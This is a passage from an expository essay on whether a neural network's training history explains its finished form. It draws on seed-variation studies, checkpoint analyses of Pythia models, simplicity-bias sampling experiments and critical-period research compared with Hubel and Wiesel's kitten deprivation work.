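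A model that only checks for shared words will conclude from "The dog scared the cat" that the dog was scared by the cat. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for a sign of such shortcuts in the weights of McCoy's models. The seed had determined only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. Juneja and colleagues mixed the weights of two finished models, A and B, in various proportions:

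mixed weights = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B), with α between 0 and 1.

They then measured how far the mixture's loss rose above the average of the two models' losses, weighted in the same proportions. A large rise means a barrier separates the models. Groups of models with no such barriers between them are in the same loss basin, which is like a valley in a landscape where height represents loss.

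McCoy's models fell into two main basins. Models in the smaller basin tended to rely on shared words regardless of order, while those in the larger one made more use of sentence structure but made other errors as a result. Models fine-tuned to recognise paraphrased questions also formed separate basins. Barriers could in principle appear just because two networks have the same units in a different order, but Juneja and colleagues looked for a better matching of the units and found none.

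The researchers needed only the finished weights and ordinary test examples to sort the models. But the models in the smaller basin might simply have been slower to reach the larger one, as Saphra, one of the researchers, recounts in The Gradient. Checkpoints saved during training of the paraphrase models showed that some models near the boundary did cross over, while those near the centre of either group became more firmly attached to it, which helps explain why both kinds of model persisted.

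Earlier work on image classifiers had mostly found that runs from the same pretrained model end in one basin. Juneja and colleagues suggested that classifying images may depend more on local textures and less on overall structure. But runs of an image model can also diverge. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes models that judge whether two shapes are the same. In the two set-ups that generalised best, most of the five runs did well on three new kinds of image, but one or two did much worse on all three. This is path dependence in a strict sense, because all the runs of a model started from identical weights and used the same data, and only the order of the training examples varied.

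### Two rules for the same parentheses

Researchers have since trained larger sets of small models to find out whether a model's internal activity can predict how it will generalise. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 networks to classify strings of parentheses. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first *j* symbols of a string of length *n*. The training strings fitted either of two rules:

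- Equal count: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*).
- Proper nesting: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*), and also *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j*.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could get them all right by following either rule. The string "())(" distinguishes the rules because it has two parentheses of each kind, but its first three symbols close one more parenthesis than they open. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those used in training. On strings like "())(", most networks followed one rule or the other fairly consistently.

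There were 18 network designs, each trained 15 times, so not all of the variation came from the seed. The number of layers and the strength of weight decay mattered most. Networks with one layer never learned nesting. For networks with two or three layers, the design and the seed together determined which rule they followed.

Using only familiar strings, Li and colleagues then looked for attention heads that distinguish the positions where too many parentheses have closed from other positions. Networks with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. But the heads turned out to play different causal roles when the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks whose heads had consistently picked out the faulty positions got worse at nesting. Networks whose heads had switched focus depending on how the string ended got better, so these heads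 had been interfering with the nesting rule even though their presence predicted it. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be spandrels, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

Someone with a single finished network could use this result without any of its checkpoints. If the network had either kind of head, that would be a reason to expect it to follow the nesting rule, but it would not show what the head does. Li and colleagues obtained similar results with 79 models that turn statements into questions, except that ablating the relevant heads hardly affected how those models treated new sentences. Both tasks were artificial, and nobody would have hundreds of training runs of a large commercial model from which to learn such a correlation.

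The experiment also produced a likely vestige. A few one-layer networks trained without weight decay judged unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone. They could not have been using this shortcut on familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Other one-layer networks behaved similarly for a time during training and then stopped. Li and colleagues infer that the shortcut remains in some finished networks, suppressed on familiar strings but not on others. Checkpoints suggested where the shortcut came from, but testing the finished network on new strings would have been enough to discover it.

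Ablation on familiar strings would have been a poor test of any of these mechanisms. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on those strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had large effects on unfamiliar strings.

### Choosing networks at random

These experiments show that runs can differ, but they do not always show that the course of training causes the difference. Suppose someone drew weights at random until a network fit the training data. Repeating this would produce different networks, none of which would have a training history. If gradient training behaves much like this, researchers can find out which network a run produced by examining the network itself, and studying its training history would add little.

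In this research a function means the complete set of answers that a network gives to a chosen set of inputs. Let P(*f*) be the probability that random weights produce the function *f*. Among functions that fit the training data S perfectly, the chance of drawing *f* is

P_B(*f* | S) = P(*f*) / (sum of P(*g*) over every function *g* that fits S).

Suppose only two functions fit, and random weights produce one of them once in 1,000 draws and the other once in 100,000. Of the draws that fit, the first function makes up 0.001 / 0.00101, or about 99%.

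*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) compared this kind of sampling with gradient training on a very small problem. The networks had seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 units and a yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, but random weights produce simple ones far more often than complicated ones. Two variants of gradient training found individual functions about as often as the sampling predicted.

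In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard (2020) extended the comparison to larger networks, including one with two layers of 1,024 units that classified handwritten digits. He trained the networks many times and counted how often each function appeared. Random draws would almost never fit so much data, so he estimated P_B with an approximation called a Gaussian process. The two sets of probabilities were strongly correlated. He concluded that networks generalise well mainly because their design favours simple functions, and that gradient training makes a secondary difference that depends on settings such as the step size.

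In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues avoided the approximation by drawing random weights for small image classifiers and keeping only the networks that classified every training image correctly. These networks classified new images about as well as networks produced by gradient training. The method works only with very few training images. If a random network had an independent 50% chance of classifying each image correctly, it would take about 65,000 draws to find one that got 16 images right and about 10³⁰ to find one that got 100 right.

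Later work complicated the result. In 2024 Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein again compared guessed and trained networks. When they made the networks wider, the trained ones generalised better but the guessed ones did not, so gradient training contributed something beyond the design. Adding layers harmed generalisation about equally in both. In 2025 Mingard and three colleagues changed the distribution of random weights so that it favoured simple functions less, and networks trained from those weights generalised worse on simple problems. This supports a role for the design's built-in preference for simple functions, but it doesn't show that the route training takes never matters.

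The sampling results do not contradict the experiments with seeds, because the two measured different things. Mingard and colleagues measured how often gradient training produces each function across many runs, whereas Juneja and colleagues examined which of several outcomes a particular run produced. Knowing how often each outcome occurs does not determine which one a given run will produce. The sampling experiments also used networks that started from random weights and learned narrow tasks, so they provide little evidence about a language model trained in several stages with different objectives.

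### Simple shapes in evolution

Evolution seems to have a similar preference for simplicity. In 2022 Iain Johnston and colleagues studied how often random genetic sequences produce particular shapes of RNA and of protein complexes. They argued that the probability of a form *x* is at most about

P(*x*) ≈ 2^(−a·K(*x*) − b),

where K(*x*) is the length of the shortest description of the form, and a and b are constants for the system. With a = 1, a form that needs 10 fewer bits to describe can be up to 1,024 times as probable. Symmetrical shapes have short descriptions because the same instruction serves for several parts. Mutation therefore offers selection many more symmetrical shapes than irregular ones.

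Johnston and colleagues concluded that many protein complexes may be symmetrical because evolution can reach symmetry easily, even where selection doesn't favour it for its own sake. A biologist who knew only the finished proteins might invent an advantage for the symmetry, which is the kind of mistake Gould and Lewontin warned about. To avoid it, the biologist would need to know how genes produce shapes, but not the history of each protein.

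The parallel with networks is close because both arguments are about how often random settings produce each outcome. But the formula gives only an upper limit on how often a form appears, and many simple forms are rare. It also leaves out the order of events, which Blount's replays showed can matter.

### Same behaviour, different parts

Two runs can agree in their behaviour, in the algorithm that produces it, or in the units that carry it out. The sampling experiments compared only behaviour. Méloux and colleagues showed with XOR networks that even one small network can be consistent with several algorithms, so matching behaviour does not establish that two runs share an algorithm or use the same units.

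In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda directly examined the algorithms in small networks that had learned a generalised form of arithmetic. In simple cases, such as adding hours on a clock face, the networks combined waves of several frequencies. Networks trained from different random seeds used the same general method but different frequencies. The following year Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on more complicated problems of this type and argued that these networks use a different algorithm. Researchers therefore need to agree on what each network does before they can tell whether two networks share an algorithm.

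Biderman and colleagues report a similar pattern in language models: the broad mechanisms are consistent across model sizes and points in training, but the specific neurons vary. They point out that researchers who average over seeds are treating the details of each run as noise. This is reasonable when studying how language models usually handle grammar, but it is a poor choice when deciding whether to trust a particular model, since an average over McCoy's 100 copies of BERT would hide the ones that failed every trick sentence.

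The evidence from evolution follows a similar pattern, both in Lenski's populations and in developmental system drift. An explanation of one case can often apply to another in broad terms even when its details do not.

Some apparent differences between networks may come from the methods researchers use to study them. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders from different random seeds on the activity of the same language model. In one case, the runs shared only about 30% of their features. Researchers therefore need to run the same analysis more than once on each network before they attribute a difference between two networks to training.

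## Observing networks during training

Comparing separate runs shows how much the results of training vary. To see how a single network reached its final state, researchers follow it through its checkpoints, much as embryologists describe embryos at successive ages. Many use the Pythia models, because their developers published 154 checkpoints for each one. These studies support the case for studying a network's history only if they find something the last checkpoint would not have shown.

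### An embryology of a small language model

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied a model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads in two layers. Biologists often compare the cells of an embryo by measuring the activity of many genes in each. Wang and colleagues treat the tokens that the model predicts as the cells, and for each token they measure the "susceptibility" of every head. This is roughly how much the head helps or hinders the prediction of that token. In outline, they

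1. make many small random changes to the head's weights, mostly ones that do little damage,
2. record how much each change raises the average loss, and how the loss on the chosen token compares with the average, and
3. calculate

susceptibility = −Cov(rise in average loss, loss on the token − average loss).

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Suppose changes that raise the average loss by 0.01 tend to raise the loss on the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat" by 0.05. Then the head helps predict that word, and its susceptibility for the word is negative. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head makes the word harder to predict.

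Each token therefore has 16 susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues plotted 260,000 tokens as points using a program called UMAP, which places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. For the finished network, the points form a long, thin shape that they call the rainbow serpent. Its "body plan" is the arrangement of different kinds of token. Tokens that most heads help to predict lie at one end, and tokens that most heads hinder the prediction of lie at the other. Repeated sequences, like the second "cat", lie along the belly, and word endings lie along the back. The belly and back become distinct between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the model is forming its induction circuit. This circuit is a group of heads that predicts repetitions by finding what followed the same word earlier.

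The "spacing fin" sticks out of the lower back. It consists of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces, and the number of preceding spaces rises towards the edge, where it reaches the hundreds. Wang and colleagues infer that the model has a mechanism for counting spaces, perhaps spread over many heads, but they cannot yet explain how it works.

The body plan and the fin are both visible at the last checkpoint, but only the earlier maps show that the fin's tokens had separated from the body by step 9,000 and later rejoined it, first at one end and then at the other. Wang and colleagues also trained the model from three other seeds. All four models grew a fin, but its tokens separated from the body in only two. Similar final structures can form in different ways, as with the vulva of roundworms.

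The checkpoints helped Wang and colleagues discover the fin. They had seen the induction circuit change the map during training, so they looked for other large changes, and the movement of the spacing tokens was the most obvious. Someone with only the final map might have noticed the fin, but would have had less reason to investigate it. UMAP can produce false clusters, so Wang and colleagues ignored any shape that did not appear over a wide range of settings. The fin passed this test, although it disappears in a plot of the three main directions of variation, which account for 98% of the total variation.

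Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, had followed the individual heads of the same model. They argue that a network's structure has to develop in a way that lowers the loss at each stage, just as the need to grow from an embryo limits the structure of an adult animal. They estimated the complexity of each head's weights at many points in training. When they grouped the resulting curves by shape, the groups matched the types they had identified from the heads' behaviour. In the mouse spinal cord, by contrast, embryonic classes do not match the physiologists' types. The match between the heads' curves and behaviour is good evidence that the types are real, but researchers could have found the same types without the curves.

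### Features tracked through pre-training

Following a feature through training is harder than following a head, because a head stays in the same place in the network, while sparse autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce different dictionaries of features. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided this problem by training one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on 32 checkpoints at once. For a given piece of text, each feature has the same strength at every checkpoint, but its pattern can differ between checkpoints. If the pattern is close to zero, the feature is absent at that checkpoint.

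Ge and colleagues applied this to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most of those lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. At about the same point, the patterns of most features shifted to nearly right angles from their earlier versions. Features that responded to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features.

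The last checkpoint contains no record of this order, and the model's test scores may not reveal such changes either. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that more abstract features, such as detectors for nouns formed from verbs, replaced features for particular tokens even after accuracy had stopped improving.

The method assumes that a feature responds to the same text at every checkpoint where it is present. If a feature's meaning changed gradually, the crosscoder would probably show it as one feature fading and another growing. Ge and colleagues argue that the training objective discourages the crosscoder from merging unrelated features or splitting a single one, though they found some splitting among very active features.

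### Fifty long-lived features

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to show that a feature's history matters. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. Then they ran the same 20,000 tokens through the models and matched features at neighbouring checkpoints if their activity correlated at 0.5 or higher. They called a feature persistent if they could follow it through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, and found 51 such features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger.

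To see whether these features mattered more than others, Stecher and colleagues removed them all from the four layers of the finished model and measured the rise in loss. They did the same with a similar number of short-lived features of the same rank, and with a group of low-ranking features that were active about as often. A feature ranks high if the tokens it responds to include most of those that many other features respond to. The table gives the rise in loss in nats (natural-log units), with 95% intervals.

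| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Short-lived, same rank | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Low-ranking | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 41% of the probability it gave before.

In the smaller model, the intervals for long-lived and short-lived features overlap, so the difference in importance between the two groups is uncertain. The overlap does not prove that they are equally important, especially as both were tested on the same text. The difference is clear in the larger model, but removing the low-ranking features there did more damage than removing the short-lived, high-ranking ones, so rank is a poor guide to importance.

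Nearly all the damage in the smaller model came from 19 of the 51 features, which mostly respond to fragments of characters and similar scraps of text. Removing these alone raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which include readable features for word endings and for connectives such as "although", raised it by 0.001. There is therefore almost no damage to explain without the fragment features, although Stecher and colleagues say that their result does not depend on them, because all 51 features meet the criteria for persistence.

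In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) call matching features between autoencoders error-prone, because Paulo and Belrose found differences between autoencoders trained from different seeds. A feature may therefore seem to disappear when the network still has it but the next autoencoder failed to find it. Strong, frequent features are presumably easier to find again, and removing them would also do more damage. Stecher and colleagues matched the short-lived features by layer and rank but not by how often they were active, so differences in frequency could still explain their result. When they repeated the analysis from other random starts, the number of persistent features changed by at most 12%, but the features themselves may have differed.

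A chain of matches could also drift. If the correlation is 0.5 between A and B and between B and C, it can be as low as −0.5 between A and C. The persistent features seem not to have drifted much, since their activity at step 1,000 already resembled their activity at the end.

Stecher and colleagues also conclude that most of the persistent group forms early, since 37 of the 51 features in the smaller model were present by step 1,000. This follows partly from the definition, which requires a feature to be found at four or more checkpoints and so excludes any that first appeared after step 40,000. They report that with a stricter threshold of six checkpoints, every persistent feature was present at step 1,000, but this must be true because step 1,000 is one of the six. Their attempt to predict persistence is more informative. Using only activity at step 1,000, a statistical model ranked a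 future persistent feature above another feature about 80% of the time. Persistent features are rare, though, and only 4 of its top 37 choices were correct.

Layer 11 of the smaller model produced no persistent features. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, its number of active features fell from 612 to 39, although the model's overall loss kept improving. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data barely changed the number. Replacing the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction did more harm than replacing it with its average, so the autoencoder had failed to describe a layer that the model was still using. Stecher and colleagues attribute the failure to a change in the layer itself, whose activity had shrunk to about 13 effective dimensions. The last checkpoint is enough to show that the autoencoder does not work on this layer, but finding out when it stopped working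 requires the earlier ones.

The experiment shows that two groups of features with the same rank can differ greatly in importance, at least in the larger model. Stecher and colleagues measured that importance by ablating the groups in the finished network. Someone without checkpoints could have done the same, but would not have known which groups to remove. Training history helped sort the features, as developmental history helped sort a fly's neurons, although features with a shared lineage are much harder to identify than neurons.

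### Heads that take over from one another

The study of "lamb" that Trott describes is a clearer example of something that can't be seen in the last checkpoint. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tested how well distances between a model's representations of an ambiguous word predict people's ratings of how related its meanings are. By the end of training, Pythia-14M accounted for 15% of the variation in the ratings and Pythia-410M for 52%. The smaller model had nearly reached its final score by step 2,000.

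Rivière and Trott tested the two heads in Pythia-14M that link "lamb" to the word before it by changing "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb". One head still linked "lamb" to "friendly", but the other now linked it to "of". When a verb supplied the clue to the meaning, neither head reliably picked it out.

Removing both heads lowered the small model's score, measured as a percentage of the intact score, by about 21 points more than removing other heads from the same layer. In Pythia-410M the difference was below 1 point. In the small model, removing the head that had kept its link to "friendly" did more harm early in training, and removing the other did more harm later. Rivière and Trott provisionally call this "passing the baton". Ablating heads only in the finished model would have shown that the second head was important, but not that the first had once mattered more.

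In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had already seen heads change roles in this way. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, one head started copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped after 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance remained stable.

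Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the finished model. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name. Tigges and colleagues then measured how much each step mattered at earlier checkpoints. Once the circuit had formed, all three steps stayed important, even as individual heads joined and left it. A researcher with only the last checkpoint could therefore have described the algorithm the model used for most of its training, but would have been wrong to assume that the same heads had always carried it out. The study tested simple tasks in one family of models, and Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

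Finding the same components at many checkpoints does not by itself show that a circuit has survived. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits stay the same across different examples of one task. With one common method, typically 89% of the heads and larger blocks in a single example's circuit also belonged to the circuit for the whole task. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own (the difference was 0.7 percentage points). Many of the recurring components seem to be ones the model uses for almost everything. Tigges and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they also tested what the heads did.

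Li and Subramani repeated the measurement at checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, another openly released model. The overlap between examples was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of training. It is hard to say what this means for the tasks because the model performed them at about chance level for most of that time.

### When order is not cause

Even the date at which an ability appears can be misleading. The last part of a language model, which He and colleagues call the readout, turns internal activity into scores for each possible next token, and it also has to learn. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" when it should choose "are". If researchers feed the same internal activity into the readout from the final checkpoint, "are" scores higher than "is". The internal activity already contained the information, but the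 early readout could not yet use it. Studies that date abilities from a model's answers, such as the one by Tigges and colleagues, may therefore record when the readout learned to use the information instead of when the information first appeared. Rivière and Trott avoid this problem because they compare internal representations directly.

Many other changes happen at about the same time. In Pythia models, the readout reorganises between about steps 500 and 1,600, most new features start to form around step 1,000, and the heads that Rivière and Trott studied change around steps 1,000 to 2,000. Two changes that coincide in this period may have little to do with each other. In Rivière and Trott's data, changes in a head's attention account for up to 77% of the variation in the disambiguation score over training, but for Pythia-14M, the logarithm of the number of training steps alone accounts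 for about 85%.

Stecher and colleagues also suggest that their persistent features "seed" later ones. The share of active features connected to the persistent group rose from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end of training. But they count two features as connected when both are active on many of the same tokens, and a feature that responds to many tokens will overlap with many narrower ones whether or not it helped them form. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

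The case that earlier features cause later ones is stronger for induction, because the mechanism is known. To predict the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat", an induction head needs information about which word followed the first "the", and it gets this from heads that attend to the previous token. Previous-token features also appear earlier in training than induction features. But researchers can establish that one head relies on another by studying the finished network, and the features would appear in the same order if simple patterns were just quicker to learn. Similarly, Harvey saw a chick's auricles beat before its ventricles existed, but this did not show that the auricles cause the ventricles to form.

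Ablating a head at every checkpoint shows how much the network relies on that head at each point, but not how the network would have developed without it. To find out whether the first "lamb" head helped the second to develop, researchers would have to disable the first one early and then continue training. They can also change the training text. *Patterning* (2026) describes doing this to stunt the spacing fin.

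## Experiments that alter development or training

In the 1960s, neuroscientists changed what kittens could see early in life and then studied the effects on their brains. Later experiments on neural networks follow much the same plan.

### Kittens with one eye closed

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of adult cats, then asked how those cells develop their responses. They knew that children born with a cataract, a clouded lens, often see poorly for life even after surgeons remove it. So they sewed one eyelid of young kittens shut for the first three months and left the other eye open as a control, as Wiesel recounts in his Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (1981). A closed lid lets in light but hides the shapes of objects. According to *Against cortical reorganisation*, Hubel and Wiesel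 had no clear idea what to expect.

When they opened the closed eye, the kittens were blind in it. Most cells in a normal cat's primary visual cortex respond to both eyes, but in these kittens over 98% of the recorded cells did not respond to the eye that had been shut, according to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*. Long closure in adult cats did not have this effect. Hubel and Wiesel later measured the change with age more closely in monkeys:

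| Age at closure | Length of closure | Shift of cortical cells towards the open eye |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 18 months | nearly complete |
| 10 weeks | 4 months | strong |
| 1 year | 1 year | moderate |
| 6 years (adult) | 18 months | none obvious |

They called the period in which closure has this effect the critical period. Early in this period, a few days of closure are enough. They closed one eye of a monkey from day 21 to day 30, then let the animal see with both eyes for four years. It slowly regained some use of the eye, but most of its cortical cells still did not respond to that eye.

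Recordings from adults could not have revealed the cause. They would have shown a cortex that did not respond to one eye, which could result from deprivation in infancy, faulty wiring at birth or a later disease. Experimenting on adults would have been misleading, because closing an adult's eye has almost no effect on the cortex and so suggests that experience is unimportant. Hubel and Wiesel could identify the cause because they chose which eye to close and when.

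Studies of the developed brain did explain what was wrong with it. In the monkeys, the cells that relay signals from the eye to the cortex were smaller than normal but still responded briskly, so the fault lay later in the visual pathway. The researchers could not tell from recordings alone whether cortical cells had switched to the open eye or stopped responding. When they injected a radioactive tracer into one eye, they saw that fibres carrying signals from the open eye had taken over most of the cortical space that normally belongs to the closed eye.

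Further experiments suggested that the two eyes compete. When experimenters closed both of a kitten's eyes from birth, more than half of the cells still responded to both, so lack of use could not be the whole explanation. In monkeys, opening the closed eye and closing the other at three or six weeks made nearly all the cells respond to the newly opened eye instead, but doing this at one year had no effect.

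Altering development taught Hubel and Wiesel about normal adults as well as about how the deficit arose. In a normal cat's cortex, cells that favour the same eye lie together in bands called ocular dominance columns. Wiesel says that experiments on cats with squints first alerted them to these columns, though they could have found them in normal adults. He adds that the deprivation experiments depended on knowing how the normal adult cortex is organised.

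Early deprivation causes poor vision, but this does not show which of its effects on the brain is responsible. *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that researchers have relied too heavily on measuring which eye a cell prefers. A cell that seems to respond to only one eye can still be normally sensitive to the small differences between the two eyes' images that reveal depth. And after blurred vision or a squint, the loss of sight does not correlate with the shift in eye preference. Gorzek and Trachtenberg think early vision matters mainly because it helps build cells that respond to combinations of features. They accept that early deprivation does permanent damage, so they disagree with the older view partly about how the adult cortex works, and researchers will have to study adult cells to resolve this.

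### Blurred images early in training

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) gave networks something like a cataract. Their networks learned to sort small colour photographs into ten classes. An epoch is one pass through the training images. The main experiment went as follows:

1. For the first *t* epochs, they shrank every image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail.
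2. They then trained the network on sharp images for another 160 epochs, as many as a control network received in total.
3. They repeated this for different values of *t* and compared the final accuracies.

If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate, with up to three times the control's error. To find the most sensitive period, Achille and colleagues blurred the images for 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30 and small or absent when it began late.

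Networks recovered fully from early training on upside-down images or with swapped class labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred images learns that fine detail does not exist, while one trained on noise learns nothing about images. They compare training on noise to rearing animals in the dark, where the critical period lasts longer.

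The finished networks showed what had gone wrong. The first layer of a normal network contains filters for fine detail, but a network that saw sharp images too late had only smooth ones. Achille and colleagues also estimated how strongly each layer's weights affect the output. Their measure, the trace of the Fisher information matrix, is

tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)‖²,

where *x* is an image, *y* is a label drawn from the network's own predictions, and ∇ gives the slope for every weight. In normal networks the middle layers mattered most. After 100 epochs of blur, the upper layers mattered more, and 160 epochs of sharp images did not reverse this. Someone with only the final weights could have found the smooth filters and predicted that the network would miss fine detail. They might have guessed that it had trained on blurred images, but could not have excluded other causes.

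Achille and colleagues concluded that no amount of further training could repair the damage. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, shows that this depends on how the further training is done. In the original experiments the learning rate fell by 3% every epoch. By epoch 100 it was down to

0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

of its starting value, so a network that first saw sharp images then could take only small steps towards using them. Pawlak repeated the experiment with another network design and found the same loss of accuracy. When he reset the learning rate to its original value as the blur ended, the loss almost disappeared.

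Achille and colleagues had tried to rule out this explanation by showing that a critical period also occurs with a constant learning rate, but they set that rate at 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment. Pawlak found that restarting at 0.001 leaves networks worse off than restarting at a higher rate, so a constant low rate is a poor control. The early blur still causes the damage under the original schedule, but the damage is permanent only because of that schedule.

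When Pawlak corrupted the early images of only some classes, the finished networks often confused those classes with the others, and he reports that changing the learning rate helped less in this case. This fault is also harder to notice, because overall accuracy can stay high. Biologists have similar reasons to be careful about the word "permanent", because Gorzek and Trachtenberg mention experiments that reopened the critical period in adult animals by transplanting young inhibitory cells into the visual cortex.

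A network with a single input also has no equivalent of the competition between a kitten's open and closed eyes. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) comes closer to the kitten experiments by using networks with two input pathways and blurring the images in one of them. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds similar competition in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, whose outputs are just weighted sums of their inputs. Damage to one pathway had the greatest effect early in training, especially in networks with more layers. These networks have none of the chemical changes that biologists usually use to explain critical periods, so a critical period can occur without them, though they may still matter in cats.

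### Neurons that favour one class

The blurred images damaged networks that would otherwise have formed normally. Researchers have also intervened to explain a structure found in ordinary networks, the class-selective neuron, which responds mainly to one kind of image. The usual measure of selectivity is

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class, μ_rest is its average for all the other classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activity of 3 for goldfish and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and almost exactly 1 if it responds to only one.

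In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues ablated neurons in trained image classifiers and found that selective neurons were no more important than others, even though a "goldfish neuron" seems to explain how a network recognises goldfish. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) then added a penalty for selectivity to the training loss. In one network design, reducing selectivity raised accuracy on new images by more than 2%. These results left open why training produces selective neurons if networks can do without them.

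Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied how class selectivity changed as ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, was trained on photographs from 1,000 classes. Its layers form four successive modules, which they number 4 to 7. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. In modules 4 to 6 it fell within a few epochs and settled at a lower level, but in module 7, the last, it stayed high.

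They also ablated neurons at many points in training, starting with the most selective. In modules 4 and 6 this did more damage in the early epochs than later, but in module 5 the trend was much less clear. In module 7, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones throughout training, presumably because the layers nearest the output have to classify the input.

Ranadive and colleagues then tested whether the early surge matters by suppressing it. They trained networks on

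loss = prediction error + 20 × average selectivity,

applying the penalty only to modules 4 to 6 and switching it on at different times.

| Penalty applied | Accuracy compared with a normal network |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onwards | much lower, with no recovery after 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | nearly the same |
| During the first four epochs only | lower at first, but recovered by about epoch 20 |

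The paper plots these accuracies as curves and does not give the gap as a percentage. The main comparison used five training runs per condition, and two smaller versions of the network showed the same pattern. A weaker penalty, with a factor of 1 instead of 20, made little difference even when applied from epoch 0.

A network can learn well with very little class selectivity in its earlier modules, as long as selectivity isn't suppressed from the very start of training. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early in training the network behaves almost like a single layer, so later layers can use class-selective signals from earlier ones as a crude shortcut. In support of this, they found that activity in the early and late modules was unusually similar during this period. They say they do not know how the shortcut helps the network learn.

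The penalty may also do harm by making neurons less informative early in training. A network that guesses at random among 1,000 classes has a prediction error of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. If its average selectivity is 0.3, the penalty adds 6, so training initially puts almost as much weight on reducing selectivity as on reducing errors. The easiest way to reduce selectivity is to make neurons respond equally to everything, but then they pass little information to later layers. After one epoch the network has useful features to preserve, and the same penalty may do less damage. The experiment therefore shows that strong suppression at the start is harmful, but it is weaker evidence that the network needs the selective neurons themselves.

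Another difference from the kittens is that networks that went without the surge for four epochs caught up once the penalty ended. The surge may speed up learning, but a network can eventually become accurate without it.

### Whether selective neurons are vestiges

Ranadive and colleagues call the selective neurons in the earlier modules of finished networks a vestige of early training. Biderman and colleagues cite these neurons as an example of why interpretability researchers should study training. The neurons are a vestige only if they were once useful, are of little use now, and remain because of their earlier use.

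There is good evidence that selective neurons are of little use in the trained network. The evidence that they were useful earlier is weaker. They mattered more early in training than they did later, but even in the early epochs, ablating random neurons in modules 4 to 6 did more damage than ablating the most selective ones.

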